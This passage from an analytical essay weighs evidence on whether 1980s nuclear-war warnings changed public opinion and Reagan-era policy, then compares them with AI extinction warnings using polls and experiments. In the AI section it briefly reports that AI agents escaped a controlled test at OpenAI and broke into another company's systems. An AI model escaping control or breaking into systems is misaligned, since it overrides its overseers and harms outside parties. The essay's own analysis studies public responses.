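McClenney and Neiss found that the frightening message produced less action among men than either of the other messages, but more among women. They attributed the difference to how men learn to respond to fear, which they called the "macho" response.

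This is the most direct evidence that a frightening message about nuclear war could discourage action, and it applies to half the population. But it comes from a single experiment, and subgroup differences often fail to replicate. The difference may also have depended more on denial than on sex, which would be a simpler explanation than machismo. People who showed less denial were more likely to act in this experiment, and women scored lower than men on denial in the student survey by Rabow and colleagues. If the result is real, opposite effects could have canceled out in the average, leading a researcher who looked only at that to conclude that fear did nothing.

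In the experiment, people who said they intended to act were more likely to do so, and a statistical model of the same data was consistent with attitudes affecting behaviour through intentions. The related thesis, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, adds that intentions depended directly on denial and on a sense of power over political events. A rise in intentions, such as the one after *The Day After*, is therefore some evidence that people acted, though weaker evidence than a count of letters.

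### Whether confidence comes before action

Activism may create a sense of efficacy as well as result from it. For example, a woman might join a local freeze committee out of curiosity, see it win a town vote, and conclude that citizens can change things. A survey taken afterwards would record both her activism and her belief, but not which came first.

Schatz's survey has this problem. He asked students what they believed at the time and what they had done over the past six months, so the actions came before the measured beliefs. Political views could also explain the correlation. Liberal students did more against nuclear war, with a correlation of 0.42, and people who share a movement's politics may find it easier both to join it and to believe in it.

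Studies that follow people over time give better evidence of what made them act. In *Activism Against Nuclear Weapons Build-up*, Waldron, Baron and colleagues (1988) used such data on students who worked in the 1984 primary campaigns for candidates opposed to the nuclear build-up. Nervousness about the arms race and a feeling of moral obligation both encouraged students to take part. Fear seems to have helped here, perhaps partly because the campaigns gave nervous students something definite to do. The causes of campaign work were also quite different from those that earlier studies had linked to other kinds of antinuclear activism, so a single explanation may not fit all of them.

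### Sandman and Valenti's advice

In *Scared stiff*, published in January 1986, Sandman and Valenti told activists to stop frightening people. Their main example was a speech in which Helen Caldicott, the paediatrician who had revived Physicians for Social Responsibility, described what would happen if a warhead exploded where her audience sat. Insiders called it the "bombing run". The group's director said she knew the speech's time had passed when someone in an audience interrupted to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

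Sandman and Valenti argued that most inactive people were neither apathetic nor openly afraid but numb, in Lifton's sense, and that more fear would make them more numb. The two knew that the research on fear appeals pointed the other way. Although a famous 1953 experiment had found that a mild lecture on brushing teeth persuaded ninth graders better than a gruesome one, two reviews from the 1980s concluded that stronger fear appeals were more persuasive overall. Sandman and Valenti replied that those studies dealt with mild worries, such as seat belts and tetanus. They wrote that graphic pictures of house fires may sell smoke alarms but are no use to a person in a burning house, though they called their conclusion a "wager".

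Sandman and Valenti recommended anger, love, hope and action in place of fear. Of the four, hope has the best support. It covers what other researchers called efficacy, which most studies linked to activism, though the study by Fox-Cardamone and colleagues is the clearest exception. Their own account of the freeze movement also fits. Sandman and Valenti thought it had drawn in millions of people in 1982 because it offered credible hope, and that many had drifted away by 1985 because it no longer did.

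The case for anger rests largely on a study of peace activists in the early 1960s, whose most characteristic emotions were fear and anger. Fiske likewise reports that activists in the 1980s were sometimes angrier than other people. But activists may be angry because they read so much about missiles, and the same studies would also justify recommending fear. As evidence for appealing to love, Sandman and Valenti cite an experiment in which strong warnings about danger to people's families won more support for community fallout shelters than warnings about danger to themselves. This supports emphasizing the danger to families, but the warnings were still frightening.

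Their most practical advice was that organisers should offer newcomers a first step that was easy, public and likely to feel effective, because people who have signed a petition look for reasons to justify having signed. They noted that people are more willing to read a leaflet after signing than before. None of the nuclear studies described here ran a fair test of this, which would ask a random half of a group to sign and then compare how much each half did over the following months.

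The advice against fear is the weakest part of Sandman and Valenti's argument. In McClenney and Neiss's experiment, the men's results support it but the women's contradict it. Other evidence against it comes from Waldron's nervous students, the activists who worried more than the public, and the viewers who intended to do more after *The Day After*. The argument also depends on most people having been numb, when ordinary inattention explains their silence at least as well. One survey, *The possibility of nuclear war*, found that people more distressed by the threat made more effort to escape or avoid it, as Sandman and Valenti would expect. But the same people also tried harder to see the situation in a positive light, and the correlation does not show that frightening them further would have made them less active.

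Fiske read much of the same research and gave more moderate advice. She wanted campaigners to keep the issue in the public's mind and pair frightening messages with solutions that people thought would work politically and felt able to carry out. Her advice fits the evidence better because it doesn't depend on fear being harmful.

### Fear appeals with and without a remedy

Reviews that combine many experiments give better evidence on pairing fear with an effective solution than any of the nuclear studies, though most of the experiments concern health. Sandman and Valenti cite two from the 1980s, with mixed results. Sutton found strong evidence that people are more inclined to act on a solution they think effective, whatever their level of fear, and that specific instructions help. He found only inconsistent evidence that an effective solution lets people respond to higher levels of fear.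 Boster and Mongeau found a correlation of only 0.36 between how frightening a message was and how frightened its audience felt. They also reported that for people who were already anxious, milder appeals worked as well as strong ones and sometimes better.

The much larger 2015 review by Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had a positive effect on average. The effect was larger when the message told people that the recommended action would work or that they could carry it out, but messages that said neither still had a positive effect. This suggests that a warning without a remedy is usually less effective than it could be, but not counterproductive.

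It is uncertain how far protection motivation theory applies to nuclear war. *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour* (Balla and Hagger, 2024) treats it as a theory of health behaviour, and health campaigns can often recommend a remedy with confidence. A nuclear freeze campaigner could tell people how to write to a senator, but nobody knew whether the letters would make war less likely.

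## From public fear to government policy

Support for the freeze hardly changed between 1982 and the end of 1983, but the warnings could still have changed policy. A government may respond to how strongly people hold a view, or to what it expects them to do at the next election, and polls may not reflect either. Graham concluded from his case studies of earlier arms-control debates that support of 60 to 69 percent usually prevails, even over powerful officials, and that support of 70 to 79 percent practically compels the government to act. The freeze had more than 70 percent support, but Reagan never proposed a freeze to the Soviet Union.

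Fear could have influenced policy in several ways. Members of Congress could have voted for what frightened constituents wanted. Voters could have replaced the people in office. A president could have changed policy early to avoid losing votes. Or the warnings could have frightened the leaders themselves, whatever the public thought. Each would leave different evidence, in roll calls, election returns, White House memos or a leader's diary.

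### The freeze in Congress

The full House and Senate tallies in the table come from Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* (1982) and its records of later votes. The committee votes come from The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze* and Time's *Old resolutions never die, they just get amended*. To "table" a proposal in the Senate is to kill it by setting it aside.

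| Date | Who voted | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1982 | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Approve a freeze resolution | Yes, 26–9 |
| 5 August 1982 | House | Replace the freeze with a text closer to Reagan's policy | Yes, 204–202 |
| March 1983 | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Approve a new freeze resolution | Yes, 27–9 |
| 4 May 1983 | House | Pass the amended freeze resolution | Yes, 278–149 |
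| 20 July 1983 | House | Cancel the purchase of MX missiles | No, 207–220 |
| 26 July 1983 | Senate | Bar funds for deploying the MX | No, 42–57 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate | Table a freeze amendment | Yes, 58–40 |
| 5 October 1984 | Senate | Table a freeze amendment | Yes, 55–42 |

The freeze lost its first vote in the full House by two votes. The House instead adopted a substitute by William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, that supported Reagan's arms talks and equal, much lower force levels. If one member had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the substitute would have failed. Seven Republicans had already defied the president in committee to support the freeze, so the campaign had some influence beyond the Democrats.

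By the following spring, the freeze had a comfortable majority in the House. Support had grown by 76 votes, though Democrats had gained only 26 seats in November 1982, during a deep recession. Some sitting members may have been responding to the state referendums, and others may have voted yes because the new resolution asked for less.

The House debated the resolution for 42 hours on six days, according to Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*. In March, members rejected attempts to make the freeze only an option and to exempt Reagan's build-up from it, as NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* reported. Opponents then kept proposing amendments. The one Reagan liked best, from the Georgia Democrat Elliott Levitas, would cancel a freeze if the two countries did not follow it with reductions within a "reasonable, specified period of time".

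The resolution's final text left the administration considerable freedom. According to Voteview's summary, the United States could keep modernising and deploying weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement, and could send its new missiles to Europe. Even under a freeze, each side could replace old weapons one for one with others of the same type. The House told negotiators to pursue an immediate freeze but also to decide when and how to achieve one. Reagan refused to support the resolution and, with some justification, called it internally inconsistent in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983). Bob Michel, the House Republican leader, claimed that "the pure 'freeze' has lost". The resolution was non-binding, and according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*, Reagan was expected to veto it if the Senate agreed.

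The votes on the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, are a better test of what Congress would give up. In late May, Reagan thanked the House for supporting the recommendations of the Scowcroft Commission, which included deploying the missile. Voteview's records show that only 207 House members voted to cancel it in July, so about 70 of the 278 who had supported the freeze did not, and that the Senate backed the missile by a wider margin six days later. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, concludes that many members supported the idea of the freeze but were not committed to it. However, most of the public wanted a freeze only if the Soviets took part, so a member who voted for a mutual freeze and against cancelling an American missile may have represented those constituents quite accurately.

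In a talk at the Wilson Center, the historian Lawrence Wittner, who gives the peace movement a great deal of credit, called the MX missile a "casualty" of mass demonstrations. The government had planned more than 200 of the missiles and eventually deployed 50. Demonstrations may have contributed, but so did cost and a long argument over where to put the missiles so they would survive a Soviet attack.

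The Senate's two votes allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The first, on an amendment by Edward Kennedy, took place on 31 October 1983, according to Voteview. That was the day of the nuclear winter conference and twenty days before *The Day After*. Senators preferred Reagan's "build-down", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983). Under that plan, each side would retire more than one old warhead for every new one. When Kennedy tried again eleven months later, the votes on his side rose from 40 to 42, according to Voteview. Other things changed in those months, including the approach of an election, but the film and the nuclear winter publicity did not win over the Senate.

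### The elections of 1982 and 1984

Voters could support the freeze without voting for politicians who supported it. In the November 1982 election, Californians approved the freeze by 52 to 48 percent and elected Pete Wilson, a Republican who opposed it, to the Senate.

In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform. Their candidate, Walter Mondale, cited nuclear winter, the television film and *The Fate of the Earth* as signs of growing public concern in *Arms Control and the 1984 Election*. But Maar judges that he failed to make arms control a defining issue, and the freeze campaign's political arm, Freeze Voter '84, achieved little. One of Mondale's advertisements, preserved in the Museum of the Moving Image's *1984 Reagan VS. Mondale*, asked voters to keep weapons out of space. By then he was arguing more about Reagan's missile-defence plan than about the freeze.

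Reagan won 49 states and 59 percent of the vote. A *New York Times*-CBS News poll found that most voters put the economy first and that those voters heavily favoured Reagan, according to The Daily Princetonian (2008). If about 72 percent of voters still wanted a freeze, at least 31 percent both wanted one and voted for him. They may have seen no contradiction, since Reagan was also promising fewer nuclear weapons.

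### What worried the White House

Long before the election, Reagan's staff feared that the freeze would cost him votes. Maar cites a March 1982 *New York Times* editorial reporting that more than half of those polled had come to see Reagan as a nuclear risk-taker. In April his national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge".

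Red Cavaney, another aide, sent a longer memo on 16 April 1982. He warned that the movement was gaining momentum and would be "exceedingly difficult" to neutralise. He advised against mocking its supporters, whose beliefs might be rooted in morality, and recommended working through the media and friendly think tanks. James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, thought the White House could win over part of the movement only by adopting "freeze language".

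Catholics, who had helped elect Reagan in 1980, were a particular worry. In November 1982 their bishops debated a letter that condemned the arms race. Maar reports that Republicans had just lost seven percent of the Catholic vote in the midterm elections. In December, an unsigned memo warned of deeper losses in 1984 and proposed drawing attention back to abortion.

These papers, which Maar found at the Reagan Library, are good evidence that the movement alarmed officials but weaker evidence that it changed arms policy, because the officials he quotes wrote mostly about presentation. For example, a staff memo listed 26 ways to respond to *The Day After*, and a friendly lobby group arranged 110 press conferences for the morning after the film aired. These efforts may help explain why the freeze did not fit Graham's pattern, since he thought the influence of public opinion also depended on how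 skilfully the competing sides made their case.

Reagan's language began to change in this period. In a radio address on 17 April 1982, he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". During the following week, when activists across the country held events about the effects of nuclear war, he said he sympathized with people who spoke of its horrors. He made both statements eighteen months before he saw *The Day After*.

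### Star Wars and the zero option

Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983, while the House was debating a freeze on building missiles. He promised that the plan would make missiles useless. Maar argues that it allowed the White House to "steal the momentum" of the freeze campaign.

Some of Reagan's allies had hoped that missile defense would weaken the freeze movement. In July 1982 Edward Teller wrote to him that defensive technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to advocates of a freeze. Gregory Fossedal of the Heritage Foundation predicted that a satellite-based system would "undercut the freeze crusade". But neither man made the decision, and their statements do not show that Reagan adopted the plan for that reason. The announcement surprised even his secretary of state, George Shultz, which suggests that it did not come from a broad political strategy.

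The plan also failed to stop the freeze campaign in the short term. The House passed a freeze resolution six weeks later, and about 72 percent of Americans still favoured a verifiable freeze that May. Polls through the end of 1983 do not support Maar's claim that popular support for a freeze began to wane after the plan and the shooting down of the Korean airliner. The Strategic Defense Initiative is more likely to have drawn attention and energy away from the campaign than to have reduced public support for a freeze.

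Offering arms reductions also gave Reagan an answer to the protesters. In November 1981 he proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union eliminated its SS-20s. Wittner, writing for the History News Network, says the administration took the idea from the banners of the European peace movement and that it seemed a safe offer because Moscow was unlikely to accept. Peace Magazine's review of *Toward Nuclear Abolition* cites insiders who said the administration made the offer only because it expected the Soviets to reject it.

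Riveles, a discussant at Wittner's talk, drew a different conclusion from the same facts. According to the Wilson Center, he described the zero option as a ploy to win public support for deploying the missiles, and thought officials had far more freedom than Wittner allowed. Another Wilson Center publication explains that the ploy kept Reagan from taking all the blame for bad relations once Moscow had rejected the offer.

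Both men agreed that officials had public opinion in mind when they made the offer. Most of that opinion was European. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration* attributes the pressure to resume talks in early 1981 to West European leaders. The American freeze campaign was still too small then to have been the main cause.

### Did *The Day After* change Reagan?

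Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on 10 October 1983. In that day's *Diary Entry* (1983) he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". Because he recorded this within hours, it is unusually good evidence of an emotional effect. But he also wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. He added that he did not know whether the film would help the "anti nukes". As with the public, the film caused distress but no obvious change in policy.

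The media scholar David Craig (2023), in an article for the website Military History Now, considers the film more influential. He attributes a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy to the events of that autumn, including the film. He also quotes Reagan comparing the film to a military briefing on nuclear war.

In his diary for 18 November, Reagan did describe that briefing, on the complete American plan in case of a nuclear attack, as "a most sobering experience", but he did not mention any resemblance to the film. He made that comparison in his 1990 memoir, *An American Life*, when he already knew how the Cold War was ending. He had also asked for the plan in October 1981, so the film cannot have prompted his interest in it.

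In the same entry, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. He and Shultz had discussed forming a small group of experts to help set up channels to Moscow. Yet he dismissed *The Day After* as "anti-nuke" propaganda and expected Shultz to "take it over" on television to justify existing policy. He is unlikely to have written this if he felt the film had refuted his policy.

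Several other events could have made Reagan want better contact with Moscow. The Soviet air force had killed 269 people on the Korean airliner. In late September a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, though nobody in Washington knew this at the time. In October a suicide bomber killed American marines in Beirut, and the United States invaded Grenada. NATO then held the Able Archer exercise, in which commanders rehearsed the steps toward using nuclear weapons.

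Craig writes that the Soviets were "seconds away" from starting a world war, which is much more certain than the evidence allows. The Bangor Daily News (2013) still called the war scare an enduring mystery. Reagan wrote in his diary about Soviet paranoia a week after the exercise ended, but he did not mention the exercise, so the diary does not show whether it influenced him.

In the months after he watched *The Day After* in October 1983, Reagan changed his tone more than his policy. The first Pershing II missiles went to West Germany in November as planned. On 16 January 1984, he gave a conciliatory speech in which he imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and talking about their children. In the same speech, he said the United States was in its strongest position in years to deal with Moscow. He also faced an election in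 ten months. The film may have contributed to the speech, but confidence in the military build-up and the need to win votes would explain it about as well.

### Who deserves credit for the 1987 treaty?

In December 1987, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated the Pershing IIs, the ground-launched cruise missiles and the SS-20s. Any explanation of the treaty has to account for why its terms were close to the zero option of 1981 and why both sides took six years to accept them.

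Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition*, argues that mass movements forced hawkish officials toward disarmament. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), argues that protest helped bring American governments to the negotiating table. The White House memos and the origins of the zero option support both arguments. But public pressure does not easily explain why the INF Treaty came in 1987. The freeze campaign had faded by then, and Reagan could not run for president again. The European protests were far larger, but they did not stop the missiles from arriving in 1983.

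Reagan's diary and his softer speeches of 1984 support Craig's argument that the film influenced policy. But the treaty came four years after Reagan watched the film, and its basic terms dated from two years before he saw it. The film also cannot explain why Moscow agreed to the treaty.

Other historians, including Paul Lettow in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) and Martin and Annelise Anderson in *Reagan's Secret War* (2009), emphasise Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. Their view fits his second inaugural address, in which he called for the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons, and his talks with Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986 about eliminating most of them. It would also explain why he stood by the zero option when some of his conservative allies objected. Maar replies that Reagan left much of nuclear policy to advisers who detested arms control. And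 if Reagan had wanted disarmament all along, that alone cannot explain why he got a treaty in his seventh year rather than his third.

Supporters of the build-up can cite NATO's 1979 decision, which paired new missiles with an offer to negotiate. Without American missiles in Europe, NATO would have had little to trade for the SS-20s. In Mackay's summary, Reagan's policy assumed that Moscow would reduce its forces only if it faced an American build-up. But when the missiles arrived, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks, so the build-up alone cannot explain why they succeeded four years later.

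Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, is the most obvious possible explanation for the treaty. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that a treaty on these missiles wait for limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, and ten months later he signed one. This sequence explains the treaty's timing better than the rival accounts do, but it doesn't explain why the United States had already offered to eliminate the missiles. The warnings may also have influenced Gorbachev himself. In 2000 he told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that scientists' models of nuclear winter had spurred him to act. But he said this long afterwards, and the failing Soviet economy gave him other reasons to want fewer weapons.

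Kemper argues in *More Than a FREEZE* that protest, opposition in Congress and arms talks together made a treaty conceivable, so it makes little sense to credit either the peace movement or diplomacy alone. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much each contributed. Between 1983 and 1987 Reagan stayed in office, NATO's missiles stayed in Europe and the American movement shrank, so the change that produced an agreement was mainly in Moscow. But Gorbachev accepted terms from 1981, which Reagan had offered partly to satisfy a frightened European public. That offer is the best-documented link between public fear and the treaty, and it came before *The Day After*, the nuclear winter campaign and the height of the American freeze movement.

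## What the nuclear record suggests about AI extinction warnings

Since 2023, AI researchers, campaigners and company executives have warned that AI could escape human control and kill everyone. As with the nuclear warnings, it is unclear how much these messages change what people believe, want and do. Researchers have studied the audiences of AI warnings much less than they studied the viewers of *The Day After*, but they have tested extinction messages in a large randomized experiment, which nobody did with the film.

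### An experiment with news headlines

Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines and opening lines about catastrophic risks from AI, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or nothing. To keep the style uniform, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items to read like the *New York Times*.

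The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted P value accounts for the many tests the researchers ran, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability of causing a catastrophe | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| The same | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
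| The same | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| The same | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms, if they happened | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A change of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up a step on the five-point scale and nobody else moving, so the headlines had a small effect on beliefs about catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The closest result to distraction was a fall of 0.42 in the second study, which the third and largest study did not replicate. The third study's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, which makes a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely.

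The experiment has some of the same limits as the nuclear ones. People saw a few headlines once and answered in the same session, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted. The "capability" question also mixed how likely a catastrophe was with how bad it would be, as Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first study. They recorded whether participants signed a petition for responsible AI development, but the article's main text does not report the result, which would have been a useful measure of action.

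Extinction warnings could also distract institutions without distracting individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, accepts the experiment as evidence that the warnings don't distract individual readers. It leaves open whether they divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### The 2025 books and a Harvard audience

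Two of the best-known warnings appeared in 2025: the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. No known study surveyed people before and after they read either one, so their effect on opinion is as uncertain as that of Carl Sagan's *Parade* article.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the closest thing to an audience study, surveyed opinions at an event at Harvard University. One question asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70 percent of American voters agreed in 2023, but only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. One Harvard audience may therefore be a poor guide to wider public opinion.

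### Did opinion move in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped a controlled test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September a researcher at Anthropic, a rival AI company, quit and warned that AI might wipe out humanity. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Pollsters then asked Americans about human extinction from AI several times in two weeks, but mostly with questions they had not asked before July.

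The longest polling series comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | 46% | YouGov (2023) |
| November 2023 | 43% | YouGov (2023) |
| November and December 2024 | 36% | MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* |
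| March 2025 | 37% | YouGov (2025) |
| June 2025 | 43% | YouGov |

In May 2023, between the first two polls, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Six months later, concern was slightly lower than before the statement. It then fell further and recovered before the events of 2026.

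YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, found that concern among liberals had risen from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while concern among conservatives had gone from 45 to 44 percent. Because the two surveys were three years apart, the comparison cannot show whether the summer's events contributed to the increase among liberals.

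Two other pollsters have figures from closer to the events. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late September, 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was "little changed" from March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. If the August sample was as large as September's 1,277, the standard error of the difference is:

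√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) = 0.019, or 1.9 points

A 3-point rise could therefore be due to chance. Neither question mentions extinction, so a change only in beliefs about extinction might not have shown up in the answers. Quinnipiac did ask about extinction in September, and 73 percent of respondents said they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but no earlier result for that question is known.

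Attitudes to AI had been worsening well before July. The Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in late June 2026, up from 37 percent in 2021, according to Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Similarly, in the 1980s the expectation of nuclear war peaked before the most famous warnings appeared.

The timing does not show that any single warning changed public opinion. The break-ins themselves could have affected opinion, as could the coverage of them, and the resignation, Amodei's essay and President Donald Trump's rejection of a slowdown followed within weeks, during an election campaign. No known poll isolates the effect of "Pacing the Frontier", a letter by employees of AI companies. The Reuters/Ipsos poll asked whether people had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, and 69 percent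 said they had. Comparing their answers with everyone else's would help a little, but people who follow such news may have been more worried to begin with.

### Agreed severity and disputed likelihood

By 1983 the world had seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and almost nobody argued that a nuclear war would be harmless. Even the dispute over nuclear winter was about how much a war would cool the planet. AI experts, by contrast, disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome such as human extinction. One AI expert questioned for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought the biggest risk was that people would rule out catastrophe as impossible. Another said that the current approach would not lead to general AI.

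*The Day After* left estimates of the likelihood of war largely unchanged, probably because the film was about the aftermath. This is one of the main findings about the film, but it is a poor guide to AI, because people who warn of extinction from AI have to argue that it is possible. The headline experiment suggests that readers partly accept that argument.

The 1980s explanation that opposing messages keep average opinion stable is stronger for AI, because experts disagree about the danger. A viewer of *The Day After* heard George Shultz accept the film's premise and defend the policy, but someone worried about AI can hear a qualified scientist reject the premise of the warnings. The public seems to have absorbed both sides. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports a survey in which 61 percent also thought it likely that AI would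 never surpass human intelligence. The two beliefs can be compatible, since people could use a less intelligent machine to destroy humanity, but many respondents had probably not settled on a view.

AI extinction has low salience among voters, much like nuclear war. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken just before the break-ins. In that poll, 27 percent said AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their two most important issues, and just 2 percent did both. So only about a third of the people who ranked AI highly expected it to cause extinction, not much more than in the whole electorate. Most of them presumably cared about something else, such as jobs.

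### One request or many

The freeze campaign made one demand, though politicians argued over what it meant. People who warn about AI have asked for a pause, slower development, independent safety tests and a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligence.

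The next table compares paraphrased questions from 2023 and September 2026 about the pace of AI development. The 2023 result comes from Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, and the others come from the Straits Times, Quinnipiac, Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which covers a survey for Politico.

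| Pollster | Choice offered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, for the AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Slow AI development down, or speed it up | 72% to 8% |
| Public First, for Politico | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue it for the benefits | 48% to 31% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing development would be a good thing, or a bad thing | 55% to 13% |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast, about right, or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
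| Quinnipiac | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Quinnipiac, same question | Slow down instead | 47% |
| Quinnipiac | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

Support for stopping or pausing AI was 30 percent in a Quinnipiac poll and 48 percent in a Politico poll conducted less than two weeks apart. Quinnipiac offered "slow" as a middle option, and many people who would have chosen a pause over carrying on presumably took it. The Politico poll also mentioned that AI could bring benefits. Using the Quinnipiac poll, a campaigner could accurately say that 77 percent of Americans want to stop or slow AI, and an opponent could just as accurately say that 70 percent did not choose to stop it.

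A ceiling effect hampered the freeze studies, and one is also likely with general questions about slowing AI down or safety standards. It is much less likely with questions about a pause, so those give researchers a better chance of detecting any increase in support that a warning produces.

### China and verification

In 1982, support for a nuclear freeze fell from 72 to 30 percent when pollsters said it would give the Soviets an advantage. China plays a similar role in the debate over AI, but the poll results depend on how pollsters bring it up.

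When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73 percent thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. But in a survey for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people said the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop it altogether. According to 최, in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, a Korean report on the Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent thought it important to compete with China. If 77 percent wanted to stop or slow development and 69 percent wanted to compete, the smallest possible overlap is:

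77 + 69 − 100 = 46 percent

Almost half of Americans wanted the country both to slow down and to lead. They may think it can do both, or they may not have considered the conflict.

AP-NORC found that slightly fewer than half of respondents called competing with China "extremely" or "very" important. The difference from Quinnipiac's 69 percent probably reflects a stricter question more than a real disagreement. Competition also divides the public more than safety does. In the Politico survey, nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries on AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

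None of these pollsters asked whether people would still want a pause if the other side kept going, which was the most important question for the freeze. No known poll asked whether a way to check that China had also paused would increase support. A pollster could test both by randomly assigning each person to be asked about one of four versions of a pause: with no conditions, by the United States alone, by both countries, or by both countries with inspections. The 1982 result is a good reason to suspect that support for a pause depends on what China does, but it doesn't show how much.

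### Companies that warn about their own products

Several of the most prominent AI warnings come from people who build AI, whereas none of the 1980s warnings described in earlier sections came from a company that built missiles. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi note that some critics think talk of extinction serves those companies' interests.

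In 1982 many people who suspected the freeze campaign's leaders supported the freeze anyway. The same seems true of AI, since at least 51 percent of the public (74 + 77 − 100) both distrusted the executives and wanted to stop or slow development. But while suspicion of the freeze campaigners was a reason to oppose their proposal, distrust of AI companies is a reason to want the government to control them. In the 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, 82 percent of voters did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves.

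Distrust could still make people doubt the warning itself. Researchers could test this by showing different groups the same warning, attributed to an executive, an independent scientist or a former employee, but we found no study that has done this.

Trump disagrees with the executives who want a slowdown, which may explain part of the gap between liberals and conservatives. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, a report on a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, found that almost identical shares of each party were more concerned than excited about AI. By September 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, so this only hints that the parties are moving apart. If they are, it would fit John Zaller's argument that politically attentive people resist messages that conflict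 with their politics.

### Everyday benefits

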